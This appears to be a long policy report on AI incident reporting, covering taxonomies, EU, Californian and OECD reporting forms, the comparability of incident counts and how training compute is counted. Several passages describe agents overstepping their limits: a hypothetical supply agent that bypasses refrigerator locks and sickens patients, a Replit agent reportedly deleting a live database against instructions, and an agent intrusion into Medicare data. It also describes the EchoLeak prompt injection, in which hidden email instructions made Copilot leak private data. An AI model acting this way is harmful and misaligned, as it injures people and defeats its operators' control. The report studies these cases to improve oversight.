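Some taxonomies, or fixed sets of categories, sort incidents by why the failure happened. With the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF), an annotator records what the system was for, what technology it used, and which technical fault made it misbehave, and marks each label as known or only potential. The causal taxonomy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is simpler and covers whether a human or an AI system caused the event, whether the cause was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment.

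Other taxonomies sort incidents by harm. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may still occur. MIT's domain taxonomy divides seven broad areas of risk into 24 smaller ones.

The labels these frameworks would give the Medicare intrusion are compatible, because each describes a different aspect of the event. Under MIT's causal taxonomy, an AI system caused the event before deployment, although people could argue about whether an agent's action counts as intentional. An annotator using GMF would enter information retrieval as the goal but could only guess at the technical fault. One using CSET's framework would probably find no tangible harm, and MIT's domain taxonomy would probably place the event under privacy and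 security.

Sidhu and colleagues argue that differing definitions create friction because a definition determines what a company must report, so governments eventually have to reconcile them. They argue that taxonomies can differ without causing this problem. One database can use several, as the AIID does on the principle that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently.

The argument holds for taxonomies that researchers apply after a report arrives, but it is weaker when a law depends on the category. The EU AI Act's reporting deadlines vary with the type of harm, so an official who files a hospital power failure under a different heading changes the company's deadline. Governments need to agree on such categories for the same reason they need to agree on definitions.

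To use several taxonomies, somebody also has to label the incidents under each one. Sidhu and colleagues found that no taxonomy had been applied across the whole AIID. Researchers can study the causes or harms of the labelled incidents, but cannot assume that the rest are similar. MIT researchers help by applying both of their taxonomies to AIID incidents in a separate tracker, but public reports limit how precise anyone's labels can be.

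*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minorities. The AIID lists the cause as "distributional bias", which could mean flawed training data or poor instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers. A developer would fix these in different ways. The paper also cites two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle. In one, something braked unexpectedly, and in the other the vehicle misread a stop sign. A taxonomy could easily record both as a collision with injuries.

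Categories also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of AI methods designed before the transformer, the architecture behind today's chatbots, would now put most incidents under "other". Adding new categories keeps the data useful but breaks the comparison with earlier years. Statistical offices deal with this by labelling a sample of old records under both the old and new categories, and AI databases could do the same if they keep the original incident descriptions.

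### One event reported in Europe and California

A crosswalk is a table that matches the fields of one reporting system with those of another. The hypothetical case below shows how much information an official could transfer to the OECD's form from reports made under two existing laws.

Suppose a Californian company runs an agent whose only job is to reorder supplies for a chain of clinics in California and France. Without being told to, the agent gets past a lock on the clinics' refrigerators and changes the temperature. Spoiled medicine makes four patients seriously ill, three in France and one in California. The model took more than 10^26 operations to train, so the laws of both places apply to its developer. The company reports the event to California as a loss of control that injured people, and to the EU as a serious incident.

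Sidhu and colleagues describe the European Commission's template as requiring little detail about causes at first. It has separate dates for the start, end and detection of the incident, product identifiers, and simple questions about what went wrong and the likely cause. The company can leave the definitive root cause for its final report. California's law requires less: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model.

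| OECD field | From the European report | From the Californian report |
|---|---|---|
| Title (mandatory) | An official writes one | An official writes one |
| Description (mandatory) | The answer on what went wrong | The short description |
| Link between system and incident (mandatory) | Provisional until the final report | Inferred from "loss of control" |
| Submitter (mandatory) | The developer | The developer |
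| Supporting material (mandatory) | Perhaps in later reports | Empty |
| Severity (mandatory) | Serious incident | Serious incident, if the description shows how ill the patients were |
| Harm type (mandatory) | Physical | Physical |
| Date of first known occurrence | The start date | The date given, which could be when the agent acted or when patients fell ill |
| Country | France, and perhaps not California | Empty, unless the description names one |
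| System name and version | Product identifiers and version numbers | Empty, unless the description names the model |
| Number of people affected | Possibly zero, if the company counts only users | Empty, unless the description gives a number |
| Autonomy level | Empty, unless the description covers it | Empty, unless the description covers it |

An official could complete most of the mandatory fields from either report. The Californian report would not provide enough supporting material, and several other answers would depend on what the company chose to include in its short description.

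The forms count affected people differently. Sidhu and colleagues found that the Commission's template focuses narrowly on users, while the OECD's covers anyone the incident affects. Because the clinics used the agent, not the patients, one company could truthfully report no affected users in Europe while another reported three affected people for the same event.

Severity is harder to convert because a "serious incident" under the EU's definition isn't always one under the OECD's. The EU's item on fundamental rights doesn't require a serious breach, so some European reports belong under the OECD's plain "incident". California's critical safety incidents cover an even wider range. On the OECD's scale, a death would be a serious incident, a minor injury could be an ordinary one, and a model that deceived its developer without hurting anyone would be a hazard or a serious hazard. An official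 can convert severity using the reasons that California requires, but not from the legal labels alone. If the official keeps those reasons with the record, someone in another country can check the conversion.

The OECD's form would leave out some information entirely. It has no field for detection, so nobody could use it to calculate how long the agent's actions went unnoticed. It also doesn't record whether a company was using its model internally. The closest field covers how widely a system has been deployed, and its lowest option is a pilot project.

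The two authorities would also hold separate records of the same event. The OECD's 29 fields include no shared case number and no list of the other authorities the company has notified. An official comparing the records would have to work out from the dates and descriptions that they concern the same refrigerators, even though one might list France and the other no country.

### Tools, permissions and logs

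Agents act through tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment account, so an investigator needs to know what an agent could do as well as what its model wrote. The OECD's form has optional fields for the system's level of autonomy, interactions between several AI systems, and steps for reproducing the incident. It has no fields for the agent's tools, its permissions or a record of its actions.

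Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from development, such as training data, the developer's standing instructions, and the software that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as a misleading web page or an account with more access than the agent needs. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in the agent's perception, interpretation, decisions or actions, though the researchers don't claim that agents think like humans. One incident can have causes in all three groups.

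They recommend giving some information in the report itself and keeping the more sensitive material for investigators:

| Information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted extracts, such as tool outputs that reveal nothing about users | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and other components, with times and identifiers |
| System | Exact versions, links to public documentation, and non-sensitive settings | Training methods and data, evaluations, and a log of changes |
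| Tools | Each tool's name and version, what it let the agent do, what it gave access to, and whether it required a login | What the agent tried to do with the tool, what came back, how it got access, and any errors |

In June 2025 researchers disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could hide instructions in an email and make Copilot reveal private data without the user clicking on anything. The public advisories describe the attack, but Ezell and colleagues could not establish from them why Copilot followed the hidden instructions. It may have misidentified them as its user's, or it may have identified them as foreign and followed them anyway. The model's written reasoning would help an investigator decide between these explanations, although such reasoning doesn't always match what produced the model's answer.

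EchoLeak would be a hazard on the OECD's scale if nobody exploited it. Reports of EchoLeak and of a very different flaw could also have the same answers on the OECD's form, because both flaws would be recorded as a contributing factor, with the box ticked for problems linked to the model.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, tried to collect details of this kind from public sources. They gathered 602 candidate records from 17 kinds of source and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487. They coded each record for which part of the system was involved, how the event began, what the agent did, how independently it acted, and whether a real party suffered harm. They disclose as a conflict of interest that their employer sells security products for agents.

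The sources did not show which tools the agent had access to for any of the 487 records, or whether the safeguards had worked for 390 of them. Journalists and security researchers rarely have this information, so better coding of public reports will not supply it, and the developer or the company running the agent would have to provide it.

The registry records whether an attacker triggered the event or the agent acted without any adversary, two situations that the OECD's form could merge. An official applying the US definition of a control incident needs this information to rule out prompt injection. The registry classifies 92 records as safety failures with no adversary. In one, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions not to change anything.

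A field with a familiar name can measure different things in different reporting systems. The OECD's form records the system's maximum autonomy level, while the registry records the highest level of independence the agent showed during the event, regardless of how the vendor markets it. An agent that can run for days without supervision, but went wrong while a person was approving each step, would score high on the OECD's form and low in the registry. Either measure is reasonable, but combining them would produce meaningless results.

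A tool field on a form is useful only if somebody still has the logs needed to complete it. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep full logs for a set period, and for longer when an incident needs investigation or the agent does riskier work. They note that Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. Under agreements with some approved customers, the developer stores nothing. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion about 54 days after it happened. Its old training runs were not customer data, but if it had deleted them after 30 days, it would have had nothing to review.

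### The banks' version

Banks faced a similar problem earlier. An international bank that suffers a cyberattack may have to notify several supervisors, each with its own form, deadline and vocabulary, while its staff are still trying to restore service. Banks wanted to prepare one set of answers that every supervisor would accept. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the financial authorities of major economies, published its Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE) in April 2025.

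FIRE covers operational incidents in general, including cyberattacks, and has around a hundred fields, about half of them optional. The required fields cover basics such as who is reporting, what happened and when. Further fields cover the incident's effects and how the bank closed it. A bank can report in stages as it learns more. As with the OECD's form, each authority can adopt all of FIRE, part of it or none.

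Staged reporting would suit AI incidents, since the company often doesn't know the cause at first. But a common format may seem less urgent to AI developers than it did to banks. Banks already had to send many reports, so a common format saved them work. A frontier developer had to send few in 2026, so any savings would come later. Banks also have supervisors who already know them, whereas an AI incident may involve a developer, a cloud company, a firm that built the agent and a customer, which don't normally report to the same authority.

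### A small core or a rich form

Outsiders can complete a short form, and their reports matter because automatic monitoring misses many incidents. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3% of the incidents. A customer who notices that an agent has emptied an account can describe the harm, the date and the product, but not the agent's permissions or training. A short form also suits the first hours after an incident. OpenAI's Lehane told The Straits Times that the company wants reporting norms like those for software vulnerabilities, where the first notice alerts the affected organisation to the problem and a detailed explanation can follow.

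A detailed form is more useful for finding causes, but many of the answers will be unavailable at first. Sidhu and colleagues suggest leaving fields such as the number of users harmed for follow-up reports. Otherwise, companies under pressure might guess, and readers could mistake the guessed numbers for measurements.

Their proposed template deals with both problems. Each report is marked as initial, follow-up or final, and an identification number links reports on the same incident. Reporters mark dates, numbers of people and economic damage as known, estimated or unknown. The template also has repeatable sections for events with several systems, and fields for how independently the system was working and what external tools it could use. It distinguishes users from other people, which would solve the problem with the patients in the clinics.

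The form also has gaps for international use. It has no field for the country where the incident happened and no severity scale. The receiving authority assigns the identification number, so an incident reported to two authorities would get two numbers. The form defines the end date as when the system returned to normal, which is hard to apply when an agent breaks into a server and then finishes its task on schedule.

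A staged approach is the best of these options, but the mandatory core needs to be larger than the OECD's seven fields. It should also include the dates the incident began and was detected, the countries involved, the developer, the system's name, the stage of the report, the legal reason for reporting, and other authorities' case numbers. Nearly all of these can be answered in a few words, and "unknown" should be an acceptable answer. For incidents involving agents, the core could add whether anyone instructed the action and which tools the agent used. Supporting material could move to the follow-up, since a company may not be able to share any on the first day.

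Any staged reporting system is weakest at the later stage. A company that has met its initial deadline has little reason to hurry with a follow-up that may embarrass it, and an understaffed authority may not ask for one. Countries that press for final reports would then have records with well-established causes, while other countries would have records full of early suspicions. If each report is marked with its stage, an analyst can at least compare first reports with first reports.

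Nobody yet knows whether officials would complete any of these forms consistently. The OECD encouraged national authorities to test its framework, but neither Perset and colleagues nor Sidhu and colleagues report a trial. In the agent registry, a second reviewer checked all 487 records but could see the original labels, so Kumar and colleagues did not calculate how often two people working independently would agree.

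Officials in several countries could test a shared form cheaply by completing it for the same 50 past incidents without consulting one another. If they agreed on dates and versions but not on severity, the OECD would need a stricter severity scale with worked examples. If they disagreed even on whether an agent had acted on instructions, the problem would be what companies had disclosed, which a new form would not fix.

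## Can countries' incident totals be compared?

Countries' incident totals could be misleading even if every country adopted the same form and its officials filled it in consistently. The number of reports a country receives depends on how it divides events into incidents, who notices them, who is willing to report them, and how much people there use AI.

Official totals are also scarce. Reports under the EU's AI Act go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*). Anyone who wants numbers today has to use public databases, which draw mainly on the news.

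### How the two largest databases collect records

The OECD's monitor, now called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), is almost entirely automatic. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event into clusters, about 1,000 of which concern AI. One language model filters out clusters that seem unrelated to harm, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the majority label is used. Another model reads three leading articles and records the harm type, severity and country. Software then finds the ten most similar events already in AIM, and a model determines whether the new one belongs with any of them.

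Contributors to the AI Incident Database (AIID) send in articles, court filings and other sources, and editors decide what each one documents. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires editors to find a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped cause it, harm or a credible near harm, and adequate evidence before creating an incident.

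Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM, and 1,460 incidents in the AIID. The two probably draw on many of the same news stories, so these counts don't show that AIM is six times as complete. Most of the AIID's submissions also came from a small group, with 123 named contributors sending in 4,932 of 5,866. If none of them reads a particular country's newspapers, few of that country's incidents will enter the database.

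### One event or many

The AIID's editors distinguish an event from the documents about it, so they add a later lawsuit or regulator's notice to the incident's existing record. They usually treat a coordinated campaign as one incident, but may also give a single victim a separate record if that would be useful. One record can therefore represent one death or harm to hundreds of people.

AIM adds new articles to an event for four days. The OECD warns that articles published after that are likely to appear as a separate event. Mengesha and colleagues think this has a real effect on AIM's counts because the press often returns to an incident months or years later. They don't measure the size of the effect. OpenAI's apology for the Medicare intrusion, for example, came five days after Australia's prime minister made the breach public. Coverage of the apology could have created a second entry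 unless the similarity check caught the repeat.

The researchers ran into these problems when they searched both databases for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in the United States. AIM had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about the general problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The AIID had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Two of the 2025 entries described harm to large groups, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. When the researchers counted harms instead of entries, the AIID's total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

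Counts of the same subject over the same two years grew threefold, sixfold, almost tenfold or at least five-thousandfold, depending on the unit. National authorities will also have to choose a unit. If a model gives a thousand people the same dangerous medical advice, one country may record a single defect and another a thousand injuries. Authorities could avoid this by recording each underlying failure once and stating the number of people harmed separately.

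### Who notices

Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters that a harm must pass through to appear in a database. The harm has to be detectable, and someone has to recognise that AI was involved. Someone must also record it, and the record has to survive and reach a person willing to report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

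Losses at these six filters compound. If four in five incidents got through each filter in one country and three in five in another, the database would include about 26% of the first country's incidents and fewer than 5% of the second's. The countries' totals could then differ more than fivefold even if they had the same amount of harm and neither had an unusually bad filter.

Some kinds of incident are also more likely to be recorded than others. A US chatbot that produces something shocking is likely to enter both databases because the story spreads on social media and the company responds. The researchers contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. The people affected may not have the money to sue, and the lender may replace the model before anyone notices the pattern. Scams can also be missed because they often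 imitate people or institutions that only local readers would recognise. For this reason, a 2026 round-up from the AI Incident Database stresses the importance of reporting in languages other than English.

Official figures can miss just as much. Research quoted by the US Federal Trade Commission suggests that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. The underlying surveys date from 2005 to 2017, before deepfake scams were common, so the current share may be different. A country where 10% of victims complained would appear to have twice as much fraud as one where 5% did, even if both had the same number of victims.

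### Who is willing to report

Sean McGregor began work on the AIID in 2018, hoping that companies and governments would build and share their own collections. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), he concedes that this hasn't happened as he hoped.

He blames companies' reluctance on liability, since a plaintiff's lawyers may be able to obtain a company's catalogue of harms. In March 2026 a US jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Many companies do collect user complaints, bug reports and reports of model flaws, which McGregor calls "incident analogues". These may be useful, but a statistician would need to know which ones involved harm before adding them to a count of incidents.

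Recording AI harms is politically difficult for governments. McGregor argues that businesses accept government collection of security flaws because it helps them too, whereas a public record of harms could increase the liabilities of powerful companies. He recommends that governments start with AI security incidents and label the data as security data. He also mentions H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026 that would define the kinds of incident and seek a path to federal reporting.

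McGregor bases his explanation on long experience rather than a survey of companies. It relies heavily on American product liability law, so it may explain less in countries where people rarely sue over defective products. His advice to governments is practical, but a country that followed it would leave wrongful arrests and biased hiring out of its first totals. Labeling those totals explicitly would at least warn readers not to compare them with a broader count.

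Journalists choose to cover some harms and not others. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reported just over 750 incidents in the AIID, about half of its 2026 total. Atherton, one of the database's editors, told TIME that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) compares how coverage is divided among 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks. That is a sensible use of news data, but a theme's share can fall even while the harm is growing, because journalists have become more interested in other topics.

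### A small example with two countries

Even perfect reporting would produce more incidents in a country where more people use AI. A rough formula combines use with under-reporting:

reports = users × incidents per user × share of incidents reported

Suppose two countries count incidents in the same way, and somebody has estimated the share that each one records.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
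| Reports | 40 | 10 |
| Users | 80 million | 10 million |
| Reports per million users | 0.5 | 1 |
| Share of incidents reported | One half | One tenth |
| Implied incidents | 80 | 100 |
| Implied incidents per million users | 1 | 10 |

Country A has four times as many reports as Country B, but Country B has more incidents and ten times as many per user. Dividing reports by users reverses the ranking, but without a correction for under-reporting, B's incident rate appears to be only twice A's.

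The reporting shares are the least certain numbers in the table. If B actually recorded a quarter of its incidents, it would have had 40 in total, half as many as A. B has the higher total only if it records less than one eighth. The conclusion about risk per user depends less on these shares. As long as A records half of its incidents, B's rate is higher unless B records all of its own.

Epidemiologists estimate what share of cases a register captures by comparing it with an independent list. If hospitals know of 50 injuries involving AI and only five appear in the authority's register, the register probably captures about a tenth of such injuries. The method fails when the lists aren't independent. For example, journalists and regulators tend to notice the same dramatic cases, so comparing their lists would make both look more complete than they are.

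### What to divide by

User counts are the easiest denominator to obtain because companies often publish them, though seldom by country. Mengesha and colleagues estimated weekly US chatbot users from ChatGPT's worldwide total, its share of web traffic and the proportion of its users who are American. Their estimates were about 34 million for January 2024 and 243 million for December 2025. But a user count gives the same weight to someone who asks one question a week and someone whose agents work all night. It also leaves out people harmed by systems they never use, such as someone arrested because of a faulty facial match.

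For facial recognition, a better measure is the number of deployments, meaning the organisations or places that have put a system into use. The researchers found a 2020 survey in which 54 of 268 US cities used the technology, but no later figures. The number of deployments can also stay the same while use grows. Police searches on one commercial service reportedly doubled in about a year, which a count of cities would not show.

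Measuring AI use by the compute that runs models would count the agents that work all night, and cloud companies already measure this compute for billing. But if a developer halved the compute needed for each answer, incidents per unit of compute would double with no change in safety. Generating a video also takes far more compute than answering a question, but isn't necessarily riskier. A country that hosts data centres for foreign customers would look very safe, while one that buys AI services from abroad would have incidents and almost no compute. To fix this, providers would have to report compute by the customer's country, and even then the totals would miss open-weight models that people run on their own machines.

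The best denominator for an incident total measures the activity that causes the harm, such as distance driven for self-driving cars. Crashes reported to the US road safety regulator rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars' total distance rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The 2025 mileage is extrapolated from company and industry figures, so the 2025 rate is less certain. Authorities could ask chatbot companies for the number of conversations and facial recognition vendors for the number of searches, and use total users only when nothing better exists.

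### Incident records as disease surveillance

Health agencies also have to track something that most patients never report. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, borrow their methods. They correct the AIID's records for the delay between an event and its publication, then adjust for exposure and media attention where they have the data. Statistical software then looks for lasting changes in the level of incidents. The aim is to place each type of harm in one of six phases:

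1. No evidence that it has occurred
2. Rare
3. Expanding rapidly, with no effective controls
4. Persistently common, with no effective controls
5. Persistent, but contained by controls
6. Rare because controls work

The researchers checked the method using data on self-driving cars. California requires every company that tests these cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days and disclose its mileage each year. The AIID had 75 incidents involving self-driving cars from July 2014 to February 2025, and the researchers compared its monthly figures with the state's from January 2019 onward.

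The AIID had no incidents in more than half of the months studied, although companies reported collisions to California in every month. The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together and 0 that they were unrelated. Allowing for late press coverage raised the correlation only to 0.199. The researchers also used each series to assign a phase to each month, and the phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

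Some of the mismatch may come from differences in scope. The AIID's incidents seem to include Teslas driven under human supervision and a few cars outside California. The paper also gives the overlap as 85 months, although its stated dates cover only 74. Correcting for both problems would probably still leave a poor match. The number of AIID incidents was flat and the number per mile fell, but the fall was small enough that it could be due to chance.

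Deepfakes had no official record to check against. The researchers used 296 AIID incidents and estimated exposure from the popularity of eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They found that the level of incidents, adjusted for exposure, rose in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of data. This result held when they varied their assumptions. But popularity on GitHub measures programmers' interest, and a scammer may use a commercial app instead.

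Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistics alone cannot determine the phase, and that experts should do so using the data as one input. They demonstrate this with self-driving cars, using the AIID's reports to identify when Waymo and Cruise started, expanded or stopped driving in California. The approach is plausible, but they made these judgements themselves, in the same paper that analysed the state's records. An independent panel that had not seen those records would test it better.

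These results are a reason not to rank countries by press totals. Self-driving cars in California get heavy press coverage, yet that coverage did not track the official record. Comparing two countries with different languages and newspapers would be harder.

### Comparing trends instead of totals

Mengesha and colleagues ask whether a particular harm is growing faster than the use that causes it, instead of using totals. An analyst first writes a question that names who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count, and the period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two periods, using an authoritative source if there is one and combining partial sources if not. If neither is available, experts give a range. If their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate.

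The trends in use and harm per use together give a harm one of four labels. It is "escalating" if both are rising, "mitigating" if use is rising but harm per use is falling, "concentrating" if use is falling but harm per use is rising, and "receding" if both are falling. A simulation then varies the estimates within the analyst's stated uncertainty to measure how often each label comes up. If the direction of either trend is too unclear, the harm is "unclassifiable".

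For chatbots and self-harm, the researchers estimated that people sought support in about 4 million US conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Chatbots responded badly in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Use therefore tripled while harm grew by a factor of 1.7, so the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about a third. The simulation gave "mitigating" a weight of 59%, "unclassifiable" 32% and "escalating" 10%.

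This result depends heavily on OpenAI's evaluations of its own models. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by the share of bad answers, which they took from those published evaluations and applied to every chatbot. The estimates of use therefore have almost no effect on the fall in harm per conversation. If other companies' models improved more slowly, the true fall was smaller.

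Of the paper's four other questions, only the one on self-driving cars got a label, again "mitigating", with a weight of 91%. The researchers could not classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, or deepfake investment scams. On cyberattacks, an annual survey by the phone company Verizon showed breaches at large financial firms falling from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The researchers think the fall at large firms mostly reflects chance and which organisations contributed data that year. An official who saw only the figures for large firms might have mistaken the fall for a great improvement.

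The method was designed to compare periods, but it also suggests a way to compare countries. A steady bias cancels out when the same source measures both periods. Suppose Country A's reports rise from 40 to 60 and Country B's from 10 to 20. If the share of incidents reported stays the same within each country, incidents grew by a factor of 1.5 in A and 2 in B, whatever those shares are. Dividing each factor by the factor by which that country's users grew would show whether use explains the difference.

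Comparing totals over time assumes that reporting stays the same, which it often doesn't. The OECD changed how AIM classifies events in November 2024 and has been relabelling older records to match, so a comparison across that date is reliable only where the relabelling is complete. A new reporting law has a larger effect. A jump in reports to New York in 2027, the first year of its reporting duties, would be weak evidence that AI had become more dangerous there.

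## How is the compute used to train a model counted?

Developers plan their training runs, pay for them and keep records, which ought to make compute easier to count than incidents. But governments disagree about which computing to count toward a model, and the two standard ways of estimating the amount can give different answers for the same run. When a legal threshold falls between those answers, whether the developer has to report incidents can depend on the counting method.

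### What each threshold triggers

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the AI Act, normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. But there are exceptions, such as a model that only transcribes speech, which does not count as general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP. Providers of general-purpose models must prepare documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material.

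A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, so its provider must evaluate it, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers allocate chips in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run begins. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how the provider reached it.

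A provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. It has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, a date this summer's amendments did not change, according to the National Law Review. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

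California's threshold is 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model on which it has used, or intends to use, that much compute. State law requires a public report with each new frontier model, covering matters such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but the company does not have to include the training compute or send the figure to anybody. California relies on each developer's own calculation, whereas the EU collects compute figures.

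New York and South Korea use the same 10^26 figure. So did the US federal government under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order also covered computing clusters with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second and networking of 100 gigabits per second (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). About 100,000 high-end chips would reach that capacity, and at full speed they could perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

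| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | 10^23 FLOP, plus the ability to generate language, images or video | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary | In force |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Notification, evaluation, security, incident reports | In force |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Incident reports and transparency reports; more for companies with revenue above $500 million | In force |
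| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Incident reports within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP | A system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations for a model; 10^20 per second and 100 Gbit/s for a cluster | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |

Proposals for international treaties disagree far more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them and finds that only four give figures. Their bans on training start at thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and licensing or monitoring starts at 10^22 or 10^25 FLOP. One proposal sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for training that follows the main run.

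### Which computing belongs to the model

Developers usually build a model in stages. Pre-training is the main run and uses an enormous amount of text and other data. Fine-tuning adjusts the model on a smaller, selected dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts it according to how well it did. Developers may also generate synthetic data with another model, or use distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher".

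The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. Fine-tuning by the same provider after release also counts, so a model released at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could cross the EU threshold a year later through updates.

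The exclusions are as important as the rule. A provider may leave out:

- evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to provoke bad behaviour), because they do not make the model more capable;
- exploratory research and failed synthetic-data experiments, if only the lessons survive;
- the training of a teacher model used for distillation;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers during reinforcement learning;
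- synthetic data that anyone can obtain;
- calculations repeated to save memory.

So discarded samples count if they came from a batch that the developer used, but a batch that it abandoned entirely does not.

California's statute defines the total in one sentence. The total includes compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The statute does not mention synthetic data, failed runs, teacher models or repeated calculations. Each company's lawyers and engineers have to decide whether to count these, and two companies could reasonably decide differently.

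The rules also differ when one company modifies another's model. Suppose a firm downloads a model that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train and uses a further 2 × 10^25 to fine-tune it. Under the EU rules, the firm normally becomes the provider of the new model only if the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original training. That threshold is 3 × 10^25 here, so the firm would not normally become the provider. In California, the original training and the fine-tuning are added together, and the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the result a frontier model. But the statute defines a frontier developer by the compute that the developer itself "has used, or intends to use", and the firm used only 2 × 10^25. The firm may therefore own a frontier model without being a frontier developer, though the statute does not settle the point.

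### Counting from the hardware

The Commission describes two methods and lets providers choose either, or another of their own. One starts from the chips. It is the earlier formula for training compute, with capacity split into the number of chips and the speed of each:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s, and U is the utilisation, the average share of that peak the chips achieved.

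Running 50,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s for 60 days (5.184 million seconds) would perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations at full speed. Real chips perform fewer because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The run would take about 9.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 35% utilisation and about 1.04 × 10^26 at 40%. Of these two, only the 40% figure would give the developer incident duties under California's law, because the run reaches the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP at just under 39% utilisation.

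Engineers could reach either figure honestly. One might average over all 60 days, including the hours when faulty machines held up the run, while another samples a few good days. The word "utilisation" is also ambiguous, since monitoring software often uses it for the share of time a chip was busy, however slowly it was working. A chip can show 95% on that measure while performing a third of the operations it could. Entering 95% in the formula would give 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, well over twice the true amount.

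A chip's peak speed is higher for shorter, less precise numbers, and chips typically perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A provider that trains in 8-bit and measures utilisation against the 8-bit peak, but enters the 16-bit peak in its calculation, would therefore report about half the real number of operations. Total processing performance, the US export-control measure of chip capacity, weights operations by their bit length, so officials can't use figures from one system directly in the other.

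The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, the actual amount of compute is within 30% of it. A provider that reports 9.1 × 10^25 might therefore have used anything from 6.4 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26. Near the EU's threshold of 10^25, an estimate as low as about 7.7 × 10^24 could be within the margin even if the run exceeded the threshold. California's definition has no stated margin.

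### Counting from the model and its data

The other method ignores the chips and works out how much arithmetic the training required. In general, it multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass. For many large language models, the Commission gives a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

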